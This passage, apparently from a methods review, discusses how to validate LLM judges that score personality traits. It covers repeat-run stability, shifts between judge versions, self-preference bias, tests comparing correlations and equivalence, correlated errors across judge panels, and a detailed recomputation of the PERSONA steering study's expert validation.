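| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

Scoring three to five times gives most of the benefit of repetition. Yagubyan reports diminishing returns only beyond about 20 runs, but that figure comes from majority votes on which of two responses is better, where close calls take many votes to settle. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs in 86.6% of cases, the majority of 11 runs matched it in 95%, and the majority of 20 runs matched it in 97%. These percentages measure stability, not accuracy, because they compare the judge with itself.

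Averaging removes only the errors that differ from run to run. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over repeated runs of one judge on LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead judges. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, still below the 50% expected from guessing. For the Qwen3 judges, errors in different runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

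A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still disagree with other judges. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score the alignment of models' sentence completions. Across repeated runs, the judge's ICC was 0.98 and 94% of its scores were identical. On 100 completions that GPT-4.1-mini also scored, Krippendorff's alpha between the two judges was only 0.63, so at least one of them must have been repeating the same errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports the judge's agreement with people separately from how often three runs give identical scores.

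### A new version is a new judge

Yagubyan's two judges came from different generations of the same developer's models. Even after 50 votes each, which should have removed most of the randomness, they preferred the same response on only 22 of 29 tasks. Replacing the older judge with the newer one would have changed about a quarter of the verdicts.

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 on four sets of human judgements. Of 18 steps from one model to the next, only two brought a significant gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. The largest Qwen3 was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (68% against 46%) but not on PandaLM (77% against 78%), so an upgrade that helps on one task may do nothing on another. Two versions with similar accuracy may also be wrong about different responses, so they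 can't be treated as interchangeable.

In their October study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared individual scores from the old and new versions of three judges, using the same machine-learning research proposals and the same prompt. They started with 48 "anchors", a fixed set that included clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals, and then used a larger pool of 220 or 300. The table gives shifts in standard deviations, and its last two columns refer to the pool.

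| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Rank correlation, old with new | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Two of these three newer judges were more lenient than the versions they replaced, although people often assume that newer judges are stricter. The average shift also doesn't show the most important changes. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, and these shifts nearly cancel out in the average. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each, so someone who read only the justifications would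 not have noticed.

#### Recalibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge goes into use. The old and new versions both score a set of anchors, with repeats to measure the noise in each version's scores. The researcher then asks three questions in order.

1. **Does the new judge still tell responses apart?** If more than half its scores fall on one value, or if it separates good anchors from flawed ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations, withhold it.
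2. **Has the order changed?** Compare the rank correlation between the two versions with each version's rank correlation with itself on a second run. If it is lower than both, rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. **Has only the level changed?** If more than 10% of the anchors cross the cut-off that matters for the study, recalibrate the scores on the anchors.

The order matters because recalibration can't fix the first two problems. No formula can recover the differences between responses if the judge gives them all a 4, and a conversion that preserves ranking can't restore the original order of two responses that have swapped places.

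These thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang chose after seeing much of their data. They then applied the rule to two new pairs of judges. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, scores on the anchors were 0.45 standard deviations stricter, enough to warrant recalibration under the rule. On the full pool the shift was larger, at 0.73, and the two versions put 33% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off. Recalibration reduced this to 19%.

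Recalibration is safer for averages than for single scores. In the pool, even the Qwen versions, which differed mainly in how high they scored overall, matched each other's scores less closely than each matched its own on a repeat run. For Qwen and Gemma, the best linear conversion between versions explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

A researcher with a validated trait judge already has good anchors, namely the responses that the experts rated. They make it possible to ask whether the new version is better as well as whether it is different. The new Gemma separated sound from flawed anchors by 3.92 standard deviations, compared with 1.00 for the old one, so some of the reordering was probably an improvement. With expert ratings available, it makes more sense to recalibrate the new judge to the experts than to the old judge's scores. Each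 trait needs its own check, because a version that scores warmth as before may give nearly every response the same score for deference. (The new Mistral's scores collapsed on research proposals but not on code reviews.)

### What an independent judge is meant to rule out

Repeating the scoring with a judge from a different developer is meant to rule out two explanations of a result. The first judge may favour text from its own model family, or its scores may reflect its developer's idea of the trait. For example, one developer might train its models to treat constant reassurance as warm, while another might train them to treat it as sycophantic.

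There is good evidence that LLM judges favour their own answers, and those of their model family, when judging quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's answers to medical questions 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. For a judge's own answers, the advantage was 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one, so the rubric barely reduced the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found the bias in scoring by rubric, and it was stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

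Some apparent favouritism comes from the difficulty of the question. A judge that answered wrongly may prefer its own answer because it can't tell which one is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, there is no favouritism. In one reading test, Llama 3.1 8B put an average probability of 33.5% on its own wrong answers and a higher one on the substitutes. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B still showed a surplus of 22.9 percentage points out of 43.5 for its own answers. Only about half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined stayed statistically significant.

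These studies concern quality, where favouring a text means scoring it higher. The effect of favouritism on trait scores is less clear. A judge that favours its own model family's style might score it higher for warmth and lower for guardedness, perhaps with no change in extraversion.

#### Telling favouritism from leniency

A judge that scores answers from its own model family higher than other judges do may be more lenient to every family. *Perception or Prejudice?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models perceive personality in videos, reports that GPT-4o-mini scored answers from its own family about one point out of ten higher than judges from Anthropic and Google did. That gap is evidence of favouritism only if it is smaller for answers from other families.

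With two judges and text from both their families, one can subtract the leniency:

family preference = (judge A on family A − judge A on family B) − (judge B on family A − judge B on family B)

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides the necessary scores, from 0 to 1, for explanations of how parts of a model work.

| Measure | Judge | GPT-5.4's work | Gemini's work |
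|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of description | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Quality of description | Gemini 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Task accuracy | Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For the descriptions, the Gemini judge scored Gemini's work 0.07 higher than the GPT judge did, but it also scored GPT's work 0.10 higher. The formula gives (0.48 − 0.60) − (0.58 − 0.67) = −0.03, which points slightly away from favouritism. For task accuracy, it gives (0.73 − 0.85) − (0.67 − 0.90) = 0.11, which points towards favouritism. Neither figure has an uncertainty interval, and the study reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own model family.

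The formula adds the two judges' preferences together, so it can't show which of them is biased, but human ratings can. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used them to measure its GPT-5 judge's extra leniency towards GPT work, described earlier, and found a difference of 0.18 points (p = 0.07). The raters did not know which model had helped with each piece of work. The result is not statistically significant, but the p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0 to almost 0.4 points, so the study can't rule out a sizeable bias. The judge's rankings also matched the raters' more closely for Claude work (Spearman 0.48) than for GPT work (0.18), but the p-values suggest only about 27 cases per family, so this difference could easily be chance.

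A judge from a third developer avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but does not guarantee independence. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

### Comparing two judges' correlations with the experts

Suppose two judges score the same 100 responses. The first judge's scores correlate with the expert means at 0.75, the second's at 0.70, and the two judges' scores correlate with each other at 0.80. The two correlations with the experts are not independent, because they share the expert ratings and the responses. If the experts rated a few responses carelessly, both correlations would fall. A test that treats the correlations as independent overestimates the uncertainty in their difference.

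Steiger's test, which the psychologist James Steiger proposed in 1980, takes the overlap into account. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two correlations with the experts, r̄ their average, and r₁₂ the correlation between the judges. The first step estimates how closely the sampling errors of r₁ and r₂ go together:

c = [ r₁₂(1 − 2r̄²) − ½r̄²(1 − 2r̄² − r₁₂²) ] / (1 − r̄²)²

The second step converts r₁ and r₂ to z₁ and z₂ with Fisher's formula and computes

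Z = (z₁ − z₂) · √(n − 3) / √[2(1 − c)]

In the example, r̄ is 0.725 and c is 0.63. Fisher's formula gives z₁ = 0.973 and z₂ = 0.867, so Z = 0.106 × 9.85/0.866 = 1.20, and p is about 0.23. Treating the correlations as independent would give a Z of only 0.74.

#### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

With a p-value of 0.23, the data are compatible with the judges being equally good, but also with a substantial difference between them. The 90% interval for the difference between the correlations runs from about −0.02 to 0.12, so the second judge's correlation could be 0.12 lower. A study with ten responses would hardly ever find a significant difference between two judges, even if they differed greatly.

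To show equivalence, the researcher decides how large a difference would matter, say 0.10, and checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. The judges in the example fail this test because the interval reaches 0.12. Their difference is not significant, but they have not been shown to be equivalent either, which is a common result in small validations. With correlations of this size, a study of two equally good judges needs about 150 responses for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.10, and about 580 for a margin of 0.05.

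Researchers have to set the margin for an equivalence test before they see the data. Zhang and Yang report several equivalence tests but took each margin from the results, as the smallest difference that the interval excluded. They describe these margins as exclusion bounds rather than proof of equivalence, because some margin will always be wide enough to contain the interval. Feng and colleagues call their two judges equivalent because the judges' correlations with the experts differ by no more than 0.02, but this compares the estimates without an equivalence test.

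Even two judges with exactly the same correlation with the experts need not give similar scores. If both correlate with the experts at 0.70, their correlation with each other can mathematically be anything from −0.02 to 1. The general limits are

r₁r₂ ± √[ (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) ]

The same limits apply to using a new judge's agreement with an old one to estimate its agreement with the experts.

### Second judges in studies of traits

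*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, mentioned earlier, compared both GPT-4o and a second judge, Qwen3.6-plus, with human raters. The two judges and three data science undergraduates scored 150 responses. The first column below is for how strongly a response expresses a value, and the second is for how far it endorses the value.

| Pair | Expression | Endorsement |
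|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and a human rater | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| Two human raters | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen | 0.804 | 0.774 |

The two judges agreed with each other more than GPT-4o agreed with the human raters or the raters agreed among themselves. The study doesn't separately report Qwen's agreement with the raters. For expression, the limits above would allow that agreement to be anywhere from about 0.21 to nearly 1, so it can't be inferred from Qwen's agreement with GPT-4o.

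In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini scored the Big Five traits in 1,080 English dialogues, 20 for each of 54 combinations of personality, role and style. The study compared the judges' average scores for each combination by root mean square error, which is roughly the typical difference in points on the 5-point scale, and their scores for single dialogues by correlation.

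| Trait | Typical difference between averages | Correlation, single dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.275 | 0.903 |
| Extraversion | 0.568 | 0.819 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.529 | 0.770 |
| Openness | 0.437 | 0.759 |
| Agreeableness | 0.295 | 0.504 |

In the extraversion column, the judges ordered the dialogues similarly, but their averages were more than half a point apart. Averaging 20 dialogues removes most random noise, so most of this gap must be a systematic difference between the judges. In the agreeableness column, the averages were close, but the judges often disagreed about which dialogues were more agreeable. A likely reason is that nearly all the dialogues were agreeable, which would make them hard to rank consistently.

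The dialogues came from GPT-5.2, and the study used Gemini as its main judge to avoid self-preference. The second judge, o3-mini, shares a developer with GPT-5.2, so comparing its scores with Gemini's could have revealed family bias, but root mean square errors don't show which judge scored higher. No people rated these dialogues, and according to the study, the comparison does not establish that the scores match human judgements.

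Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, checked their judge against people indirectly. They scored 53 traits with gpt-oss-20b, a model they could run themselves, after comparing it with GPT-4.1-mini, which an earlier study had checked against people. Both judges scored text from a third model that was steered to be evil, to hallucinate or to be sycophantic, and their average scores rose similarly as the steering became stronger. This comparison covers three of the 53 traits, and they report no correlation for it.

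Each link in such a chain makes agreement with the experts less certain. If GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.70 with the experts and gpt-oss-20b at 0.90 with GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-20b's correlation with the experts could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94. Zeng and colleagues also find that the traits their models show by default in clinical conversations, such as empathy, are ones a psychologist independently considered desirable. This is reassuring, but a judge that gave every good reply high scores on every desirable trait would produce the same pattern.

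### Nine judges, two effective votes

Researchers often argue that scores are probably right if judges from different developers agree on them, which assumes that the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption with nine models from seven developers. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, which is a different task from rating traits. Kohli compared their answers with the most common answer among 100 people.

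Kohli marked each of nine judges right or wrong on 1,000 items and then correlated these marks between judges. The average correlation was 0.391. The formula used above for responses to the same question gives an effective number of judges of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.13 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

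Using judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less alike. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different developers. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

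Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.67. By a rougher calculation, ten human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones.

Nobody knows yet whether errors in trait scores are as strongly correlated. If they were, averaging nine equally accurate judges would reduce the typical error to 68% of a single judge's (√(1/2.18)), compared with 33% if the errors were independent. Averaging would not reduce any error that all the judges share, such as rating long replies as warmer.

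### What a second judge still detects

A second judge can still find errors that are peculiar to the first. With Kohli's average error rate of 32% and error correlation of 0.391, a second judge would be right on about 41% of the items that the first got wrong. That is less than the 68% expected if their errors were independent, but still enough to make a second set of scores worthwhile. Disagreement between judges also helped identify likely errors in Kohli's data. The majority was right 90.9% of the time when all judges agreed, but only 63.1% when at least one disagreed.

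Responses on which two judges disagree are good candidates for expert rating. The experts should also rate a random sample of the responses on which the judges agree, because errors that both judges make can only be found there. Since judges can agree by making the same error, disagreement on a trait is a clearer result than agreement. In Contreras's three-provider panel, the average correlation between judges on deference was only 0.32, which shows that at least some of the judges don't measure it well.

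#### Measuring shared error in trait scores

Trait scores aren't simply right or wrong, but expert ratings make a similar calculation possible. Let a and b be the two judges' correlations with the experts, corrected as before for noise in the expert ratings. If the judges' errors were independent, their scores would correlate with each other at a × b. The correlation between their errors is

φ = (r₁₂ − ab) / √[ (1 − a²)(1 − b²) ]

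Suppose both judges correlate at 0.60 with the expert mean, which has a reliability of 0.67. Correcting for that reliability puts each judge's correlation with the true score (a and b) at 0.73. If their errors were independent, the judges would correlate with each other at 0.54. If they correlate at 0.85 instead, the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.313/0.463, or about 0.68, and the two judges are equivalent to 2/1.68 = 1.2 independent judges. Uncertainty in the reliability carries over to this estimate, so it needs a bootstrap interval.

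The study of value expression almost allows this calculation, but it doesn't report Qwen's correlation with the human raters. If the correlation of 0.760 between raters is used as the reliability of one rater, GPT-4o's correlation with a human rater rises from 0.748 to 0.748/√0.760 = 0.86 after correction for rater error. If Qwen were equally accurate and the two judges' errors were independent, their scores would correlate at 0.74. The observed correlation of 0.804 would then imply an error correlation of about 0.26. But if Qwen correlated with a human rater at 0.82 rather than 0.75, shared error would not be needed to explain the 0.804. Qwen and the raters scored the same 150 responses, so Qwen's correlation with them could be calculated without new ratings.

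## A published validation recomputed: ten traits, three experts, two judges

Feng and colleagues, who presented PERSONA at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, compared two LLM judges with three experts on ten traits. Both judges' correlations with the expert mean averaged 0.91. This is good evidence that the judges can rank steered responses much as experts do, but it doesn't show how well the experts agreed with each other or how the judges would do on ordinary responses.

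### How the study worked

To build a vector for "outgoing", Feng and colleagues had a model answer questions under system prompts that asked for outgoing behaviour and under prompts that asked for the opposite. The vector v is the difference between the model's average internal activations in the two cases. Steering adds it back while the model writes:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer of the model and α is the steering strength. A negative α suppresses the trait.

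The questions for the human check came from the BFI-44, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o turned items into everyday situations, such as preparing for a job interview the next morning. For each of ten trait poles, the steered model answered five questions at each of four steering strengths (−1, 0, 1 and 2), for a total of 200 responses.

Three experts with PhDs in AI and sociology and expertise in personality psychology rated all the responses. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same responses. All five raters used the same 1-to-5 rubric, and none saw the steering strengths or the other raters' scores. In the table, r is the Pearson correlation with the mean of the three experts' ratings.

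| Trait | Expert average | GPT average | Claude average | r, GPT | r, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.40 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Consistent | 3.13 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Dependable | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.25 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Careless | 2.22 | 2.15 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Outgoing | 3.47 | 3.50 | 3.45 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Solitary | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Compassionate | 4.17 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
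| Self-interested | 2.38 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Nervous | 2.82 | 2.75 | 2.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Calm | 3.98 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| **Average** | **3.29** | **3.28** | **3.28** | **0.91** | **0.91** |

This is a better design than most. Moskvoretskii and colleagues and Izawa and colleagues showed their raters only pairs from opposite ends of the scale, whereas these experts also rated responses from the middle. The results are separate for each trait, and the second judge faced the experts directly instead of only being compared with the first judge. The table also gives average scores, so a reader can see that neither judge was more than 0.08 points more lenient or severe than the experts on any trait. (With 20 responses and a standard deviation of one point in both sets of scores, such a difference is uncertain by about ±0.2.)

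### Twenty responses, not sixty

Feng and colleagues describe the correlations as based on "60 ratings per trait". Those ratings cover only 20 responses, each rated three times, and the judge scored the same 20 responses. The 95% Fisher interval for a correlation of 0.91 therefore runs from 0.78 to 0.96, rather than the 0.85 to 0.95 that 60 independent responses would have given.

The 20 responses may hold less information than 20 independent ones, because they answer only five questions. If the correlation between responses to the same question is 0.3, the 20 are equivalent to about 20/1.9 = 10.5 independent responses, and the interval widens to 0.67–0.98. The 0.3 is a guess, and five questions are too few to estimate it well.

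The average over ten traits is much more precise than the result for any one trait. If the traits were independent samples of 20, the interval for the average would be about 0.88 to 0.93. So there is good evidence that the judges did well overall, but hardly any that they did better on some traits than on others. If GPT-4.1-mini had a true correlation of 0.91 on every trait, ten samples of 20 should produce correlations from about 0.82 to 0.96. The actual range, 0.88 to 0.94, is narrower. One possible reason is that every trait had the same four steering strengths, which leaves less of the spread to chance.

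### What the steering strengths do to the correlation

Steering from −1 to 2 produces responses that differ far more than an assistant's usual ones, and a wider spread raises the correlation. If ordinary responses varied half as much as these, the same judge would correlate with the experts at about 0.74. With a third of the spread, the correlation would be 0.59.

The design could even produce a high correlation when the judge and the experts agree on nothing except how strongly the model was steered. In the main results, GPT-4.1-mini's average "outgoing" scores at the four strengths, given earlier, become 1.9, 2.8, 4.4 and 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a variance of 1.43. Suppose the judge's scores and the expert means both have these averages, and both vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.5 but with no relation to each other. The correlation over all the responses would still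 be

1.43 / (1.43 + 0.25) = 0.85

This can't be the whole explanation, because "self-interested" responded very little to steering, with averages of 4.8, 7.7, 12.6 and 20.8 out of 100. The same calculation gives only 0.19 for that trait, but the judges reached 0.89 and 0.90. Either the judges agreed with the experts about differences between responses at the same steering strength, or the validation responses varied more than those in the main results. The second is quite possible, since the questions were different. The experts' average was also higher. It was 2.38, while the main results average 11.5 out of 100, or 1.5 on the shorter scale.

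The experts' averages for each strength would help here, but the table combines all four strengths. This also weakens one of the study's conclusions, because an average over four strengths can't show whether a trait resisted steering. Feng and colleagues take the low expert averages for "self-interested" and "careless" as confirmation that safety training makes a model resist these traits. But in their main results, steering at strength 1 raised "careless" from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100, the largest increase of any trait, and elsewhere they call the trait "vulnerable".

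The experts rated each response on only one trait, so their ratings can't be used to test for halo. Another experiment in the study gives some evidence against halo in the LLM judge. Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" vector at strength 1 and raised the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. GPT-4.1-mini's agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while its extraversion score rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. A judge that scored a single overall impression would have raised both by similar amounts. However, the experiment covered only one pair of traits, and no expert rated those responses.

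### How well did the experts agree?

Feng and colleagues report no intraclass correlation for the experts. They report Krippendorff's alphas of 0.86 to 0.90 among three experts for a different task, rating the quality of the benchmark's scenarios. In the validation, they give standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.32 for the expert averages but do not define them. These could describe the spread of the three ratings of each response, which would mean the experts agreed closely, or the spread of the experts' overall averages, which would reflect only differences in leniency.

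The correlation gives a rough lower limit on the experts' reliability. Because of the reliability ceiling, a correlation of 0.91 implies that the expert mean has a reliability of at least 0.91² = 0.83. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one expert's reliability would then be at least 0.83/(3 − 2 × 0.83), or about 0.62. Both figures assume that 0.91 is exact and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts'. At the lower end of the interval, 0.78, the limits fall to 0.61 for the mean and 0.34 for one expert.

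The judge may be better or worse than another expert, depending on how far the true reliability is above this limit. The table compares both the judge and a left-out expert with the mean of the other two experts' ratings.

| Reliability of one expert | Left-out expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The judge would be far better than a typical expert in the first case and slightly worse in the second. The published figures are compatible with both cases.

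*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a more recent validation, supplies the missing comparison with agreement among humans. Three annotators and a judge applied the same checklist to 100 paired instances. The judge's kappas with the three annotators were 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700, and the kappa among the annotators was 0.619. These values are much lower than 0.91, partly because kappa is a different statistic and the scores are for single checklist items. But they are easier to interpret, because they show that the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators also agreed poorly on the dimensions where the judge did poorly, which suggests that the criteria were at least part of the problem.

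### Are the two judges equivalent?

Feng and colleagues conclude that Claude has "equivalent reliability" to GPT-4.1-mini, by which they mean that its scores track the experts' scores equally well. Testing this for a single trait requires the correlation between the two judges' scores, which they do not report. If both judges correlate with the experts at 0.91, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.

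Suppose it is 0.95. The quantity c in Steiger's test is then 0.74, and the standard error of the difference between the two correlations is approximately

(1 − 0.91²) · √[2(1 − 0.74)/20] = 0.028

The difference is therefore uncertain by about ±0.05, or ±0.09 using Zou's confidence interval. The gap between the methods is a sign that 20 responses are very few. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compared ten tests of such differences, using simulated samples of 20 to 200. Five had error rates too far from the intended 5%, and none of the other five was robust to every departure from a bell curve that he tried. Scores from 1 to 5 at four fixed steering strengths are unlikely to follow a bell curve.

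On one trait, the data can't show that the judges are equivalent within 0.02, the largest difference in the table. They might show equivalence within 0.10 if the assumed 0.95 is right. The free software *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) can check whether a difference exceeds a limit set in advance, using only the three correlations and the number of responses.

The claim is stronger for the ten traits together. GPT-4.1-mini's correlation is on average 0.004 higher than Claude's, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.015. A t interval for the average difference runs from about −0.007 to 0.015. The interval treats the traits as separate samples, although the same three experts rated all of them. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that the two judges agreed with these experts about equally well on average.

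The two judges may also have made the same mistakes. If they correlate with each other at 0.95 and the expert mean has a reliability of 0.90, their errors correlate at about 0.37. If the reliability is 0.95 instead, their errors correlate at 0.61. Both missing figures, the correlation between the judges and the reliability of the expert mean, are needed to work out how much independent evidence the second judge adds.

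### Three judges with almost the same averages

In a separate comparison without experts, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score steered responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages for two of the ten traits.

| Trait and steering strength | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive, −1 | 42.3 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
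| Inventive, 0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| Inventive, 1 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| Inventive, 2 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested, −1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Self-interested, 0 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Self-interested, 1 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Self-interested, 2 | 20.8 | 21.1 | 20.5 |

The three averages were close, never more than 3.4 points apart across all ten traits and four strengths. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini typically differed by more than half a point out of five on extraversion in the study of personality, role and style described earlier.

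Two judges can have equal averages and still disagree on every response. If one judge gives four responses 80, 90, 80 and 90, and another gives them 90, 80, 90 and 80, both average 85 but their correlation is −1. Averaging also reduces random disagreement. Each average here covers the answers to 20 questions, so if two judges' scores for a single response differed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of only 10/√20 ≈ 2.2 points.

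Average scores are the relevant evidence for the claim that steering works, and those from judges built by three developers show the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues also use averages when they compare how two judges' scores rise with steering strength. Anyone who wants to score individual responses needs the correlation within each steering strength instead.

### What the experts checked and what the study used

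The study relies on LLM judges for four main results, and the expert check matches the scoring method of only one.

| Result | Judge | Scoring | Compared with the expert check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait scores at each steering strength | GPT-4.1-mini | 0 to 100, with a rubric for each trait | Same judge, different rubric and questions |
| Effects of scaling, adding and subtracting vectors | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 to 5 | Same judge, rubric and kind of question |
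| PersonalityBench | GPT-4o | 1 to 5, after a short explanation | Different judge and prompt |
| PERSONA-EVOLVE | GPT-4.1-mini | Choice of the better of two responses | Same judge, different task |

The rubric change in the first row is probably the least serious, because the judge is the same and the definitions are similar. But the expert check still can't show what a score of 45 out of 100 means to an expert.

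The last row is more of a concern. On PERSONA-EVOLVE, a set of 800 dialogue scenarios, the judge preferred the steered response up to 91% of the time. But the published prompt labels the responses "Steered" and "Non-steered" and always puts the steered one first, so the judge may have favoured a label or a position. The human check can't rule this out, because its experts and judges did not know the steering strength.

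The study's best-known result, an average of 9.60 for steering against 9.61 for fine-tuning, comes from PersonalityBench. Each average is the sum of the mean scores for two opposite poles, so the maximum is 10. *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark and also reported a human evaluation, in which five raters ranked five methods' responses to 200 questions by how well they expressed the trait.

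| Method | ChatGPT's score | Raters' average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 2.37 |
| Changing selected neurons | 9.43 | 2.27 |
| Detailed description in the prompt | 9.43 | 2.32 |
| One adjective in the prompt | 8.39 | 2.79 |
| Adjusting attention heads | 6.93 | 3.40 |

The judge and the raters agreed on the two weakest methods. The judge scored fine-tuning highest, but the raters ranked it third and hardly distinguished the top three. People may therefore not notice a difference of 0.18 points near the top of this scale, let alone one of 0.01.

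The scores for fine-tuning and the five other comparison methods in PERSONA are identical to those Deng and colleagues published, to the second decimal. Feng and colleagues say they evaluated all methods with the same configuration, but the matching scores suggest that they reused the earlier ones. If so, the 9.60 and the 9.61 come from separate scoring runs, possibly with different versions of GPT-4o, and comparing them assumes that the judge did not change between runs.

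### The figures that would settle the rest

The study establishes that two judges from different developers can order steered responses much as three experts do, for both poles of all five traits and with little difference in average scores. A few more figures would show how far this extends:

1. **The experts' intraclass correlations for each trait**, for a single expert and for the mean of three, along with each judge's result in a comparison that leaves out one expert at a time.
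2. **The correlation between the two judges for each trait.** This would allow a proper equivalence test and an estimate of their shared error.
3. **The correlation within steering strengths.** To calculate it, one subtracts the average for each strength from the judge's scores and from the expert means before correlating them. A value near 0.9 would show that the judge does much more than detect steering.
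4. **The experts' average at each strength**, which would show whether people also see "careless" rise sharply and "self-interested" hardly move.
5. **Scores for the same 200 responses from GPT-4.1-mini with the 0-to-100 rubric and from GPT-4o with the PersonalityBench prompt.**

The first four need only the ratings and scores that Feng and colleagues already have. The fifth would take 400 calls to the judges and no further work from the experts.
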